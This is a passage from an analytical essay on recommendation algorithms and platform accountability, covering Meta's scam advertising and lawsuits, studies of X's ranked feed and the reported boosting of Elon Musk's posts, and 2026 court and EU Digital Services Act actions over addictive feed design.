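American courts have mostly had to decide whether anyone can sue Meta over these advertisements. Section 230, a US law of 1996, protects internet companies from liability for material that other people post. In March 2026 a Californian judge ruled on two similar cases about fraudulent share schemes on the same day. In one, the victims said that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and made some of the images, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. In the other, financial professionals whose names the scammers had used complained that Meta had reviewed, targeted and amplified the advertisements. The judge accepted the defence in that case, as Mondaq's *How To Survive A Section 230 Defense* explains.

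Under these rulings, Meta might be liable for helping to write a fraudulent advertisement but not for using its ad auction to choose the person most likely to believe it. In June the judge nevertheless dismissed the victims' case on the separate ground that federal securities law overrode it, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In August Meta was again relying on Section 230 against the professionals, according to Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026).

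Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, a month after the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, did. Both complaints allege that revenue guardrails held back Meta's work against scams, according to CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*. On 22 October, Rhode Island filed the first such suit by a US state, seeking penalties, repayment to consumers and an order to change Meta's practices (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The state bases its case on the gap between what Meta told consumers about fraud and how its advertising system worked, according to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*. It accuses Meta of deceiving people as well as running a harmful system. Meta calls the suit unfounded.

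On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on their screens billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Help Net Security reported in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) that Meta had listed these scams as a risk in each of its first four annual reports under the Act, and that the risk had stayed much the same, so Meta can hardly claim it didn't know. Stone answered, "We flat out reject this," and said that Meta had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

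Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or nearly $10 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Staff had expected $1 billion in penalties and thought the riskiest advertisements earned $7 billion a year. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but a fine near it would make that earlier calculation look bad.

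Meta has also moved towards verifying its advertisers. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and, according to Stone, 70% by the end of 2025. The company wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026, IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reported. But an unnamed EU official said in December that Meta's existing measures were "easily circumventable" and didn't properly establish a scammer's identity, according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*.

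### Is advertising the cause?

Advertising gave Meta a reason to tolerate scams, but the same documents contain evidence that it can't be the whole explanation. In December 2024, staff estimated that users met 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid advertisement, such as fake dating profiles and fraudulent listings on Facebook Marketplace. These unpaid scams outnumbered the scam advertisements. Meta may have left them up because policing them was expensive, which is also a commercial motive, but any large service would have that expense, whatever its source of income.

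Google and TikTok also sell advertisements, but they seem to have been stricter than Meta about scams. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its business in China found that TikTok was also stricter than Meta. If companies with the same source of revenue behave so differently, advertising alone doesn't determine how much fraud they accept.

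The Brookings essay on Twitter, among other sources, makes the wider claim that recommenders seek engagement because of advertising. Stray and other researchers reply that engagement suits product goals under any business model. A service that nobody uses can't sell subscriptions, attract donations or justify a public grant.

Netflix is a good test because it carried no advertisements for most of its history. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, then Netflix executives, explained that viewing time rose and fell closely with the share of members who kept their subscriptions. The company therefore judged new algorithms by both viewing time and cancellations. In April 2024 Netflix told shareholders that it treated time spent as its "best proxy for customer satisfaction". By then it was also selling a cheaper subscription with advertisements, so this statement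 is weaker evidence than the 2015 paper.

However, the incentives aren't identical. Suppose one service charges $15 a month and another earns 10 cents from advertisements for every hour of viewing. If a customer goes from watching 20 hours a month to 60, the subscription service still earns $15, while the other's income rises from $2 to $6. Both services want to keep a customer who might leave, but only the one that sells advertisements gains directly when a loyal customer watches more. This supports part of what the Netflix engineer argued in the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, though it doesn't show that Netflix had no reason to want more viewing.

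Public broadcasters have an even weaker commercial motive, but they measure engagement too. The BBC is funded mostly by a licence fee on British households and shows them no advertisements. Its annual reports give the share of people who use it each week and the time they spend, partly because a broadcaster with a shrinking audience would struggle to defend a compulsory fee. In *Inform, educate, entertain… and recommend?* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, found public broadcasters using measures of engagement alongside attempts to measure diversity and other public aims. A broadcaster with editors and a legal duty to inform people has more reasons to overrule the engagement measures. It also doesn't auction advertising space, so fraudsters can't pay to reach its viewers.

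Selling ad space to strangers is a fairly specific cause of scam advertising, whereas services with very different sources of income pursue engagement. Critics who blame advertising for both therefore have a much stronger case about scams.

### Would more competition help?

Some critics think weak competition matters more than how a company makes its money. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), the legal scholar Dina Srinivasan argued that Facebook promised strong privacy while it was competing with MySpace and other rivals, then tracked its users much more closely once those rivals had declined. Facebook sold advertisements in both periods, so advertising alone can't explain the change. On this view, a company can treat its users badly when they have no alternative.

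Some of the scam documents fit this argument. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers, who had more power to hurt the company than ordinary victims did. Meta's revenue from China more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, and fraud came with that revenue.

But Meta has rivals. In November 2025 a US judge, James Boasberg, ruled against the Federal Trade Commission because it hadn't proved that Meta still held a monopoly. He found that TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta for people's time. Someone can dispute how he defined the market and still accept that competition for attention is intense. As Vendrov argued in 2019, that competition may itself push companies to keep people on their apps for longer. Competition also works badly against harms that customers can't see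 in advance. People choose an app because their friends use it and they like the videos, and few know how often it shows scams until they have lost money.

Regulation in Taiwan changed Meta's behaviour while its competitors and source of income stayed the same. In 2024 the government ordered large platforms to verify all their advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. The government says that scam advertisements about investments fell by 96%, although it had also taken other measures. In its own tests in places that required verification, Meta found an immediate drop of up to 29% in scam advertisements.

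An advertiser blocked in Taiwan could still bid for users in other countries, so Meta's auction system then showed its advertisements there more often. Staff noted that both the revenue and the harm had shifted abroad, and thought that only verifying advertisers worldwide would stop this. They estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost by blocking advertisers, and that Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks. Meta decided to wait until governments required it. In another internal analysis, Meta estimated that laws making it liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, which gives some idea of how much of the cost of fraud it was leaving to others.

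## X, where the owner can change the ranking

Taiwan's fines worked on Meta because Meta was protecting its profits there. An operator who wants something other than money may respond differently. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, took it private and renamed it X in July 2023. Journalists have reported that he ordered changes to the ranking so that more people would see his posts. Researchers have studied X closely, partly because they could compare its ranked feed with the chronological feed that users could choose instead.

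### Ranked posts and recent posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked timeline and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the posts in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see posts like that on Twitter. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in either timeline, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of accounts.

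In the ranked timeline, 62% of political posts expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the opposing political side appeared in 44% of ranked political posts and 37% of chronological ones. Users also said the ranked posts made them feel slightly worse about their political opponents.

Users rated whether they wanted to see more posts like those in each timeline, on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". The average was 0.53 for the ranked timeline and 0.51 for the chronological one, but for political posts alone it was 0.47 for the ranked timeline and 0.52 for the chronological one. Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that ranking made people spend more time on the service. Ranking therefore increased use while choosing political posts that users were slightly less keen to see more of.

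This supports the technical account, because the software predicted what people would do and partly missed what they said they wanted. But the gap is small, and users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, which counts against the claim that engagement ranking simply overrides people's wishes. The audit also can't show whether Twitter's managers would have given up some of that extra time to choose better political posts. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether the fault was a specification error or a conflict of interest.

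Milli and colleagues then tried a different objective, keeping the ten posts that each user most wanted to see from the twenty or so the user had rated. Anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because users had marked down posts from the other side and posts attacking their own. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before. So a feed can follow its users' stated wishes more closely and still do little for political understanding. The researchers could greatly reduce the hostility by breaking ties in favour of posts without it, but that rule came from them, not from the users' ratings.

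Twitter can choose from far more than twenty posts, so a real feed built on stated preferences might include civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### A feed ranked by values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI computing conference in 2026, describes a way to rank posts on X by the values they express instead of how people react to them. The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes pleasure, novelty, tradition, power and caring for others. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. Users could then set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the software ranked the posts by their weighted total. X's own formula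 similarly uses a weighted total of predicted actions.

A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for every other value gets a total score of 6 for a user who weights caring at 1, and −6 for a user who weights it at −1.

In the participants' existing X feeds, pleasure and novelty were the strongest values ("hedonism" and "stimulation" in Schwartz's terms). On a measure that counted posts near the top more heavily, values concerned with the individual scored 4.1 on average, and values concerned with other people scored 1.6. Forty-seven participants could adjust the weights on all 19 values, and their feeds gained more posts about the welfare of others than about status or wealth. Across the re-ranked feeds, the new order had almost no relation to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

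Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. All the posts came from X's ranked feed, so the figures can't show how much of the pleasure and novelty came from the ranking and how much from what people post. The language model was also slightly less reliable than a typical human rater on both of those values, although it did as well or better on 16 of the 19. A correlation near zero means two orders are unrelated, which would also be true if X had shuffled the posts at random.

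In the main test, participants saw a feed ranked by their chosen values next to X's version and had to pick out the one ranked by their values. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 76% of the time when the researchers ranked by a single value that mattered to them, and about 62% of the time when they had adjusted several weights themselves. But they may not have preferred the feed they recognized. The Netflix engineer's complaint about people who ask for documentaries and watch crime shows could apply here too.

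### The owner's posts

Both studies treat X's feed as the product of a formula that maximizes engagement. In February 2023 that may have been only partly true.

On 12 February, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views and Musk's got a little more than 9.1 million. At 2:36 the next morning, Musk's cousin James, who was working at Twitter, asked its engineers for urgent help with "debugging an issue with engagement across the platform". Platformer reported this in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and documents.

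About 80 engineers worked on Musk's lower reach under threat of dismissal, according to Futurism's summary of Platformer's report. A Platformer reporter, whose posts Balloon Juice reproduced, wrote that the engineers' change boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. It also let them bypass the filters that normally stop one person from filling a feed. Engineers had suggested to Musk that his audience might have shrunk because so many people had blocked or muted him. But iMore's *Elon Musk broke Twitter because Joe Biden got more likes than him* quotes Platformer as saying there were "legitimate technical reasons" for his lower reach, so the engineers may have had a real fault to fix.

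Musk called the story "bogus" and said that Twitter would sue the "disgruntled employee" he held responsible (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*).

The audit by Milli and colleagues ran from 11 to 27 February. Musk's posts appeared 151 times in the users' chronological timelines and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, where they made up roughly one post in twelve. The next most common account in the ranked timelines was the president's, with 295 appearances. An ordinary engagement formula would reward Musk's huge following and many replies, but he gained 1,236 appearances from the ranking, and no other account gained more than 144.

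The audit is useful support for Platformer because it didn't depend on Twitter's staff or documents. But its totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether Musk's posts became more common after the game. They also can't show who gave an order or why. Milli and colleagues say only that Musk seems to have received an abnormal amount of amplification. The evidence for his intention comes from Platformer's sources.

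If those sources are right, the audit's "engagement-based" timeline also included a rule that had little to do with predicted engagement. Some of the difference between the two timelines could come from Musk's posts, and the audit is better evidence of what Twitter showed people that month than of what engagement ranking does in general.

James Musk's message is the clearest example so far of the language the critics object to. He described one man's disappointing audience as a fault "across the platform" that engineers should debug. Even if they did find a bug, a normal repair would have meant treating Elon Musk's posts like everyone else's. Boosting a single account was a decision about whose speech should reach people.

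### What the published code can show

On 31 March, about six weeks later, Twitter published some of its ranking code. Musk presented this as radical transparency and a way for volunteers to improve the system, but Robison (2023) reported for Fortune that the company had released only "portions" of the code. Besides the weights described earlier, the release showed that the ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

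Neither of the February changes that Platformer reported altered those weights. If the factor of 1,000 multiplied a post's final score, a post by Musk that scored 0.01 would count as 10 and beat Post B in the earlier example, which scored 0.64. Somebody who inspected only the weights on likes and comments would conclude that the system treated every author alike.

Code published at the end of March also can't show what was running in the middle of February. Outsiders can't confirm that a company's live system matches its published one, and code doesn't normally record who asked for a change. Such releases, including the 2026 one without weights, help explain the general design, but they are poor evidence of the owner's instructions.

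### Switching the ranking on and off

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports that about half of the posts in X users' timelines come from accounts they don't follow. The operator therefore has a lot of influence over which strangers people hear from. To find out whether this affects political opinions, researchers have to change some people's timelines and leave others' unchanged.

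For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X users without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people. Roughly three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest had been using the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as the effect of turning it off.

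| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Effect of the opposite switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% | −1.6 points |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | −1.0 point |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% | −0.8 points |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | +0.2 points |

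Turning the ranking on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction and led them to give higher priority to issues Republicans tend to stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime. Turning it off had no statistically detectable effects. Neither change detectably affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. So the reactions in the 2023 audit, where people felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading particular posts, may not add up to lasting hostility.

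Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two switches to the accounts people followed. People who turned the ranking on came across conservative activists and began following some of them. People who turned it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from many of them. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one.

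The explanation is plausible but not certain. The result for turning the ranking on comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, which is unusual. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for these and other measured differences, but people who seek out a setting may also differ in ways a survey doesn't capture. The effect seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

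What people saw changed less than the headline result might suggest. Conservative posts made up about 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the ranked one, while liberal posts went from 32% to 33%. The ranking favoured conservative posts, but users still saw nearly twice as many liberal ones. The share of posts from news organizations changed much more, falling from 27% to 11%. Some of that drop would probably happen under almost any ranking because, as Milli and colleagues note, news outlets post so often that they crowd a chronological feed.

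None of this shows that Musk wanted the feed to make people more conservative. Ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes on average as chronological ones, so an ordinary engagement formula could have produced the tilt if posts by conservative activists attracted many reactions. The experiment also took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. They say the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but their experiment compares two feeds under one owner, so it can't measure how much his preferences mattered.

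A study of the 2024 election campaign points more directly to the owner, but its evidence is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic, media researchers at two Australian universities, compared engagement with Musk's account and with other prominent accounts. According to the abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, engagement changed suddenly around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump. Musk's posts gained more engagement than the others did, and the researchers thought a change to the ranking might be the reason.

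But a gunman had tried to kill Trump earlier the same day, and Musk had just become a major figure in the campaign, so people had good reasons to read more about politics and look up Musk's posts. Engagement rose for all the political accounts in the study, as Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* reported, although Republican-leaning accounts gained more in views than Democratic-leaning ones. Tech Policy Press called the findings preliminary. The researchers inferred from the timing that the ranking had changed, and a political motive for that change would be a further guess.

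### Misaligned, or aligned with its owner?

A reader of the research on values could argue that X's feed isn't misaligned, because it keeps people using X, as its owner wants. The Brookings essay saw the same direct alignment in Twitter. This argument reasonably describes engagement ranking, and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports it, since people who switched to the ranked feed were less likely to cut down their use of X.

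"Aligned with its owner" is a poor description of the boost to Musk's posts, because it could refer to the company's commercial interest or to Musk's personal wishes. These would conflict if engineers were right that many people had blocked or muted him, since showing his posts to everyone would annoy some of the users whose attention X sells. Platformer reported that Musk wanted a larger audience, and nothing in the reporting suggests that he expected the change to raise revenue. The boost was also not a specification error, since by Platformer's account Musk asked for more prominence and got it.

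This is a problem for the critics' argument as well as the technical one. The critics start from the claim that operators choose engagement because it makes money. That fits much of what Facebook did after 2018, but an owner who overrides the engagement formula to promote himself has a different motive. The critics are right that ownership matters here, and an account of X that mentioned only proxies and predictions would leave out the owner's orders. But they often list advertising, ownership and market power together, as if they were one cause.

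Twitter's history suggests that the commercial reason for engagement ranking is separate from the owner's power over ranking. Twitter was already ranking posts by predicted engagement and selling advertisements when it had many shareholders and no controlling owner. Removing Musk would therefore not remove the commercial reason. And if X earned all its revenue from subscriptions, its owner could still tell engineers to multiply the reach of one account by 1,000.

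A remedy for the advertising incentive has to change what the company earns from holding people's attention, whereas limiting the owner's power means restricting what one person can order, or at least making the order visible to somebody who can object. For example, a rule could require X to disclose any instruction that favours a named account. If X had obeyed it, this rule would have exposed the reported boost, but it would not have affected angry political posts that ranked higher because people replied to them.

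Fines may also work less reliably on an owner with political aims. Musk gave more than $100 million to a pro-Trump campaign group in about three months of 2024, according to Graham and Andrejevic. The donations show that he was willing to spend heavily on political influence, though not that he altered the ranking for Trump. Such an owner might accept a fine for the sake of that influence, even one large enough to make scam advertisements unprofitable.

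Letting users turn the ranking off wouldn't fully solve either problem. X already offered that choice in 2023, but most people in the experiment had left the ranking on, and turning it off made no measurable difference to their opinions.

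## Court and regulatory cases over addictive feed design

Outsiders can seldom prove why an operator ranks posts as it does, and even the reported orders at X leave the motive open to dispute. Courts and regulators can often decide who is responsible without establishing motive. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their apps, a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta's apps were a public nuisance, and the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design broke EU law. None of these outcomes is final. Meta and YouTube have appealed in Los Angeles, Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico, and TikTok can contest the Commission's findings.

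### Between accident and intent

To win a negligence case, the person suing has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, fell short of it and so caused them harm. They don't have to show that the defendant wanted to hurt them, and they don't have to show that it knew of the danger if a reasonable company in the same position would have known.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, described carelessness as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

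cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that switching off autoplay at night would cost a video service with a million young users $2 million a year in advertising, and that autoplay gives one in 10,000 of those users an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. The expected harm is 100 × $50,000, or $5 million, which is more than the lost advertising, so leaving autoplay on would be negligent. Juries don't normally do this calculation, and much of what an ill teenager loses has no price, but the comparison puts the company's lost revenue and the user's illness on the same scale. The test that Anna Stepanov described at Facebook, under which a fix must not reduce interactions too much, included only the company's losses.

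Negligence can cover both a specification error and a conflict of interest. A company may fail to notice that its metric rewards something nobody wants, or it may notice a harm and tolerate it because the feature makes money. Critics therefore do not have to rely entirely on records of what managers knew, because a company that never looked for harm can also be responsible if it should have looked.

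### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She alleged that autoplay, recommendation algorithms and constant notifications made it nearly impossible to stop, and contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial. Her lawsuit served as a test case for thousands of similar ones filed by families, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026).

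Her lawyers had to get around Section 230, which Meta has also invoked over scam advertisements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), they focused on features the companies had built, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, rather than on users' posts. The defendants often objected during the trial that the questions were straying into content.

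On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, knew the platforms could harm minors, and failed to give adequate warning. The jury awarded KGM $3 million for the harm and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%, as CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported. The jurors were not unanimous, and at one point they told the judge they were struggling to agree about one defendant. Meta's share is $4.2 million, less than its average revenue for 15 minutes in 2024, so the verdict matters mainly for the other lawsuits.

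Some news reports described the verdict in stronger terms than a finding of negligence requires. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) said the jury had concluded that the apps "were deliberately built to be addictive". To award punitive damages, the jurors also had to find "malice, oppression or fraud". But California law treats conscious disregard for other people's safety as a form of malice, so this finding doesn't mean the jurors thought anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to make a child ill.

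KGM's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting children. One reportedly said that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are good evidence of a commercial aim, and they make it hard for Meta to claim it was surprised that young children used its apps. They are weaker evidence that Meta knew it was harming those children, because children would also return to a harmless app they enjoyed. The jury also heard weeks of other evidence, including testimony from Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram.

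In early June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

### Deception and public nuisance in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on two legal grounds, which the court tried separately. On the first, deception, a Santa Fe jury found on 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, that Meta had misled the public about the risks its apps posed to young people's mental health and about the danger of sexual exploitation, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico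 court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The state used internal documents, former employees and expert witnesses to show a gap between what Meta knew and what it told people, and a company can be liable for such a gap whatever its feed was meant to do.

The second ground was public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of testimony without a jury and ruled for the state on 6 August. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) quotes his comparison of Meta to a factory whose pollution spoils the air for everyone. He wrote that the harm to children spreads to their families, schools, hospitals and the police. Economists would call these wider harms externalities, as the Brookings essay did in discussing Twitter. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million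 into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

Meta had argued that it could not have created a nuisance because it had not interfered with a "public right", such as access to clean air or water. It also pointed out that young people in New Mexico use other companies' apps. Other courts will have to consider the same arguments, since more than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have filed nuisance suits against social media companies.

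Biedscheid also ordered Meta to set monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrict notifications and tighten controls on adults' contact with minors. These measures will last five years. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reported that he said Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm or restricting infinite scroll and autoplay. The court held Meta responsible, as some critics want courts to do, but left the company in control of its ranking objective even though Biedscheid had found the ranking to be part of the nuisance.

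New Mexico won a much larger judgment against Meta in October, in a separate case that was not about addictive design. Another judge, Francis Mathew, ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, and at $5,000 each the penalty would have been about $219 billion. Such sums depend mostly on how a court counts violations, so they are a poor measure of the harm people suffered.

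### European rules for recommenders

A European regulator has more power over the ranking itself. The Digital Services Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), puts its strictest duties on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million. Five of the Act's articles bear directly on feeds, as Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) and the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explain:

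| Article | What the company has to do | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, with any options for changing them | Platforms that use recommenders |
| 28 | Give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security | Platforms open to minors |
| 34 | Assess "systemic risks" every year, including those from its recommender | Very large platforms |
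| 35 | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the recommender | Very large platforms |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user | Very large platforms |

The risks in Article 34 include "actual or foreseeable" damage to fundamental rights, the protection of minors and people's mental well-being. A company can therefore break the law by failing to examine a foreseeable risk, even if nobody has proved that its feed made anyone ill. This resembles the "should have known" part of negligence, but the Commission doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue.

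The company is also the first to describe the risk. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 report to the Commission. TikTok accepted that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm them even if no single video breaks its rules. But it attributed the risks for adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". Docherty and Biega had criticized technology companies for this habit of treating problems with a product as problems with its users.

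TikTok then gave a single rating to a broad category that also included social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. According to Isola, part of the evidence for the lower rating was the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. However, TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, "dispersion", is meant to break up runs of similar videos that are within the rules. The number of removals is not evidence that dispersion works, because TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a teenager fifty permitted ones about dieting.

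### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) said that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A Commission spokesman said TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*. Docherty and Biega had argued that engagement data would reveal few signs of addiction. TikTok can easily observe both signs the Commission cited, but teenagers may use the app late at night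 for reasons other than compulsion.

The Commission issued further findings about the protection of minors in July, and on 6 November it addressed how TikTok ranks videos in its "For You" feed. It said the feed could draw people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Users can tap "not interested" on a video, but the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch. It wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*.

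Suppose a feed scores videos with two invented weights. It multiplies the chance that a user will watch a video to the end by 10 and the chance that they will tap "not interested" by −2, then adds the results. If a teenager has a 60% chance of finishing a dieting video and a 40% chance of tapping "not interested", the video scores 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.2. A cooking video, with chances of 40% and 5%, scores 4.0 − 0.1 = 3.9. The feed shows the dieting video first, although the teenager is eight times as likely to reject it. If the feed ignored the chance of finishing, the scores would be −0.8 and −0.1, and the cooking video would come first.

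A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). In February, a campaigner had told Computer Weekly that TikTok's addictive design was "not an accident, it's a business model" (*European Commission*). But the Commission only has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, not that it harmed people for money.

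Most of the Commission's evidence is technical. Officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They said they had enough information without seeing the exact algorithm. The Commission is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which is understandable but means that independent researchers can't check its work. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence and challenge it.

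These cases count against the claim that a technical description protects the operator. In Los Angeles, a user's lawyers talked about "design" because a case about content would probably have failed under Section 230, so engineering vocabulary helped the user to sue. In Brussels, a regulator can use a claim about the relative weight of two signals to tell TikTok what to change. But the critics are right that the technical evidence was useful because the law had already made the operator answerable for its design and, in the American cases, because lawyers could ask what its managers had known.

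### Free expression, cause and choice

American companies can argue that ranking posts is a form of speech, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted this for platforms that select posts according to their own content rules. It left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do. This makes it harder for a company to claim to be an editor while also saying that its feed just reflects people's behaviour or that the results are an accident.

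The plaintiffs also face a difficulty, because nobody can fully separate a feed's design from its content. Infinite scroll keeps people awake only if some of the videos interest them. The Commission deals with this by objecting to repetition instead of to particular videos, but limits on repetition can still affect speech. A rule that spaces out videos about eating disorders might hide some in which people describe how they recovered. Article 34 requires companies to consider free expression, among other rights, when they assess risks, but the Act doesn't settle the conflict.

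Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is hard to dispute as a general statement, but it doesn't fully answer a negligence claim. KGM's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, and an illness can have more than one substantial factor. Meta's argument is stronger against New Mexico's claim for the cost of treating the state's young people, because someone has to estimate how much of the problem Meta caused.

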